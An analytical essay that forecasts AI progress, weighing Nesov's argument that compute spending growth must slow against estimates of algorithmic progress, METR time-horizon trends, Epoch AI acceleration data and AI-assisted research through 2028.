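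Computing power therefore grows about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55× a year. Better chips account for about 1.4× of this annual growth. The rest comes from spending, which grew about 2.35× a year between the 2024 and 2026 systems. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the 2028 cost borderline plausible but thought spending would probably not reach the 2030 figure unless AI had become far more capable by then.

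If spending on each system stopped growing after 2028, computing power would grow only as fast as chips improved, at 1.4× a year. It would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. At 1.4× a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years (log 2,000 ÷ log 1.4), until around 2050.

Commenters on the essay persuaded Nesov to bring this date forward. One pointed out that Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink if its customers stopped increasing their spending every year, so the same money would buy more chips. Nesov replied that this could happen only once. Even a 60% fall in the cost of a system would save less than three of the 22 years.

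The same commenter estimated long-run growth from the supply side. If factories made 1.3× as many chips each year and each chip became 1.2× as efficient, total computing power would grow about 1.56× a year. Nesov got almost the same result by assuming that the largest companies' spending would grow about 1.1× a year, an assumption based partly on the similar pace at which the biggest technology companies had grown since the dot-com boom of 2000. At 1.55× a year, the second 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years and ends around 2045.

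Another commenter thought Nesov might be too optimistic about chips, because designers need ever more money and researchers to keep improving them. If spending on chips levels off, the improvement may slow too. Nesov agreed that this would deepen the slowdown, but thought the benefits of the current spending boom might take years to appear.

Data from 2026 fit the early part of the forecast. The Abilene system would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the same as the largest site Epoch AI expected by July 2026. But Nesov's $140 billion system for 2028 would have about 15 million, four times what Meta plans for Hyperion at the start of that year. A developer could combine several sites or add chips later in 2028, but the largest single sites seem to be falling behind Nesov's trend.

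Actual training runs are further behind. Nesov calculated that the Abilene system could train a model with about 4e27 FLOP, more than four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could have used its existing chips for longer, so a lack of money for the largest system can't explain the gap. This suggests that the cost of a training system is a poor guide to how much compute developers will put into one model.

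Spending, however, has grown more than Nesov's argument requires. The $140 billion system for 2028 would cost less than a fifth of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Nesov suggested, based on today's largest technology companies, that a technology mildly useful to everyone in the world might bring its sellers about $100 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning at that rate by the third quarter of 2026, and their revenue was still growing fast.

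Even the $770 billion system now looks more plausible. A developer that replaced such a system every two years would spend $385 billion a year. If that were a third of its revenue, it would need revenue of about $1.2 trillion a year, or 17 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold over the previous year, though from a much smaller base.

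A company earning more than a trillion dollars a year from AI wouldn't contradict Nesov's forecast, which allowed for that kind of commercial success. If system costs kept growing 2.35× a year, a single developer's system for 2032 would cost $4.3 trillion, about 13% of US GDP. Higher revenue could delay the slowdown by a few years, but could prevent it only if the economy began to grow at a pace no country has ever sustained.

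## What slower compute growth would do to forecasts

Slower compute growth would slow AI progress only to the extent that progress depends on compute. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If those improvements continue at their present pace, they will offset part of a slowdown, but there is good evidence that many of them also need growing compute.

### How fast algorithms improve

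Algorithmic progress means needing less training compute to reach the same result, through better model designs, training methods or data. If the compute needed for a given score falls by two thirds in a year, algorithms have progressed 3×.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress in pre-training are close to 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8× a year. Dario Amodei guessed about 4×, and a study of falling prices for open models estimated about 3×.

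Estimates of algorithmic progress that include post-training are higher and much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that a model's capability rises by *k* each time the natural logarithm of its compute rises by 1, and by Δ*b* each year because of better algorithms. A year of progress then reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). With *k* set to 0.18 based on Meta's first Llama models, Δ*b* is 0.30 and progress is 5.3× a year. Using Llama 2 instead gives 3.7×. Together, the 95% intervals span 1× to 10×.

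*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) found algorithmic progress of 16× to 60× per year by tracking the smallest training run that reached each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. That range probably overstates progress at the frontier, because later models may have been trained on earlier models' answers. The Rosetta Stone study excluded distilled models for a similar reason.

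The low-end estimate comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained small models using every combination of the public methods and datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that better designs mainly helped by making very large runs possible.

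Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but that the estimates rest on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions. The rate matters a great deal for forecasts because, if compute grows 4× a year, algorithms contribute somewhat less than compute at 3× a year but far more at 10×.

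### Why better algorithms may need more compute

Developers need compute to run experiments that test ideas for better algorithms. They may also need it to benefit from the ideas they find, since some methods save a lot of compute only in large training runs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM and found that algorithmic innovations save more compute at larger scales. At the performance level of a Transformer trained with 1e15 FLOP, all the innovations tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 in total. At the scale of 2023's largest runs, the estimated reduction was about 3,360×. The switch to Transformers accounted for 72% of that on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The paper's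 conference version raises the total to 6,930× and attributes close to 90% of the logarithmic gain to methods whose benefit grows with scale.

A large part of measured algorithmic progress came from using old ideas in ever larger training runs. If runs stopped growing, that part would stop too, even if researchers kept having new ideas at the same rate.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this effect is small over a single year. In an invented example, a developer trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would take 1e26 FLOP, so the new methods seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the developer should test the 2026 methods with only 1e25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5e25 FLOP to match that smaller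 model, the true gain is 2.5×. The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements, whereas the LSTM comparison covers a far larger increase.

There is also some evidence that a developer can find better algorithms with little compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the start-up, which says it doesn't yet have 100,000 chips, matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4's larger version with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. Measured by pretraining loss, the saving was 45× on research papers and 127× on mathematical reasoning. Magic's next run, which was ten times larger, cost about $4 million. These results count against the view that only the largest budgets produce large savings. But Magic could build on years of research that larger companies paid for, so they don't show that the whole field could progress as fast with less compute.

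### Compute and algorithms together

Forecasters often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. The two growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude. If compute grows 4× a year (0.60 orders) and algorithmic efficiency grows 3× (0.48 orders), effective compute grows 12× (1.08 orders).

The table shows what happens if compute growth slows to 2× a year, or to 1.55×, the long-run rate that Vladimir Nesov expects after money runs short. In the second column, algorithms improve 3× a year regardless of compute growth. In the third, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth. In the last, AI systems that do research produce two years' worth of progress at the 3× rate every year, so algorithms improve 9× a year.

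| Growth in compute | Algorithms unaffected | Algorithms slow in proportion | AI doubles algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.56 |
| 2× a year | 0.78 | 0.54 | 1.26 |
| 1.55× a year | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.14 |

With compute growing 2× a year, overall progress falls to 72% of its former rate if algorithms keep improving at the same pace, and to 50% if their improvement slows in proportion to compute growth. If AI speeds up research enough, progress is faster than it was before compute growth slowed. Forecasters disagree mostly about which of these three assumptions is right.

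### Forecasts of task length

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out the third column in detail in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from METR, which evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

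Their model has two equations. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to

yearly improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find faster. After a while, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experiments take fixed shares of research compute, halving the growth of research compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

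They tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes models of several sizes trained with much the same methods. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. The fitted slope of 0.454 means that ten times as much compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8. The line flattened a little for the largest models, but less so after correcting for how much text each model was trained on.

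Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that models would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay the one-month milestone by seven years.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after it starts. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives almost five years late.

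The results are sensitive to the shape of the curve. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed returns to compute to decline, as the slight flattening suggests, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven. Accounting for growth in the number of human researchers made little difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

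They deliberately left out AI systems that do research. On their figures, with a weight of two thirds on labour and λ/β at 0.95, offsetting a fall in compute growth from 4× to 2× a year would require the effective research workforce to grow about 6.7× a year instead of 1.6×. Hiring could not achieve that, but it might be possible if AI systems did much of the research.

The forecast has two other weaknesses. Compute and time horizon both grew exponentially until 2025, so almost any model that links them fits the past data, even if the model is wrong. The starting trend is also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would cut the doubling time to about five months. METR measured a time horizon of 39 minutes for o1. Reaching one month from there takes eight doublings, which at that speed would end in spring 2028, before most of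 the projected slowdown. If the faster trend lasts, it removes the delay to this milestone but not to later ones.

### Whether the recent acceleration was a one-off

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of progress: the ECI, the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, checked how well they predicted the next six months, and repeated this with more data each time.

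Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with a one-time jump between them. The second line was two to three times as steep as the first. Several other upward curves fit almost as well. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers haven't focused on in RL, though it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

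In a comment on an AI forecast, Matheus Popst objected that such an acceleration may be temporary, because developers are scaling up expensive methods from very low baselines. Popst added that AI-assisted research can't have caused the ECI to speed up, because the speedup came at least 18 months before AI helped researchers much with writing code.

Epoch AI's result fits this objection well. The steeper trend is close to the threefold speed-up that equal log-linear returns would produce while post-training was expanding. The measures that accelerated are also mostly in mathematics and programming, where RL works best. But a lasting acceleration would have produced the same data, so the two explanations differ mainly in their predictions about future progress.

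Progress had not slowed by early 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 on the Epoch AI index in March 2026, up from GPT-5's 150 seven months earlier, which is about 15 points a year. Under the simplest version of the objection, progress would have slowed once post-training became a large part of the budget, probably by then.

One explanation is that different companies expanded post-training at different times. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Neither company has sped up twice. Anthropic may have started large-scale reasoning training later, and it then took the lead as OpenAI had before. If so, the two companies' temporary accelerations look like one long one.

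Pre-training also recovered. Cotra and Denain reported that OpenAI's pre-training loss was falling seven times faster, which more RL can't explain. This is evidence against the idea that all recent progress came from expanding post-training, but the speedup may be partly temporary too. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI also had chips it hadn't yet used for a larger run. If the speedup came from this backlog of research and chips, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used it up.

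Benchmarks may also exaggerate how quickly models have become more useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google reported. OpenAI's reported horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Real work is less tidy than a test, so a slowdown in real-world usefulness could come at a different time from a slowdown on benchmarks.

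### AI-assisted research

The strongest reason to expect algorithms to make up for slower compute is that AI systems have begun to help develop new ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's Codex added code that took very high effort on about 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025, and on about 8% a year later. But more code doesn't necessarily mean better algorithms. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

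According to Naam's summary, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was speeding up the company's progress. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup.

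dprkay re-plotted the public data and found that a jump with the larger Mythos model, followed by a trend about 1.6 times as steep, fitted quite well. Hiring may explain part of this, since two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quoted mentioned it as a major factor. dprkay also suspects that RL's share of training compute is now too high to double again, in which case that source of growth has already ended.

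AI-assisted research could in principle keep accelerating even on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson explains that this depends on *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

Whitfill and colleagues' λ/β is the same ratio as *r*, and their value of 0.95 is just below the threshold of 1. But if experiments need compute that isn't growing, only labour can grow. With a weight of two thirds on labour, the ratio falls to 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64, and research would speed up for a while and then slow again. These values come from rough estimates for one company, but 0.64 is far below 1. Research would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if *r* were at least about 1.5.

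Data could be another constraint. Patel and Han found that most of the gain in pre-training came from better data, but filtering the same web text can't keep producing gains forever. If model-written text turns out to be a poor substitute, this source of progress will run out. But AI systems could be good at choosing data, because they can train a small model on each version of a dataset and see which version works best.

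### What to expect by 2028

The best ECI score has risen about 14 points a year since its growth sped up by roughly 90% in 2024. Returning to the old trend would mean about 7 points a year.

People who expect a marked slowdown, such as Nesov and Popst, give different reasons, which imply different dates. If the recent acceleration came from expanding post-training, the best score should be rising by about 7 points a year by the end of 2027, even if total compute is still growing 4× a year. If compute growth then halves and algorithmic progress slows with it, the rate would fall to 3 or 4 points a year. This second slowdown may only start in 2028, so not seeing it by then would be weak evidence against it.

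Others expect progress to slow but not stop. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset this. If the recent trend otherwise continues, halving compute growth would mean the ECI rises by 7 to 10 points a year, depending on how much algorithmic progress slows. Time horizons would double perhaps every seven to ten months instead of every five.

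The most optimistic forecasts rely on AI-assisted research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic also expects progress to speed up without much larger runs. If they are right, the ECI should still be rising by at least 14 points a year in 2028, even if compute growth has clearly slowed. OpenAI's pretraining loss should also keep falling quickly after any backlog is gone.

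If research compute is still growing 4× a year in 2028, fast progress will count against the view that the acceleration came from expanding post-training. But we will learn little from it about how much a later slowdown in compute would matter. Davidson's proposed measurement would help answer that question sooner. A developer would train a model using its newest methods and last year's amount of compute, then publish the result to show how much of its progress it could have made without more compute.
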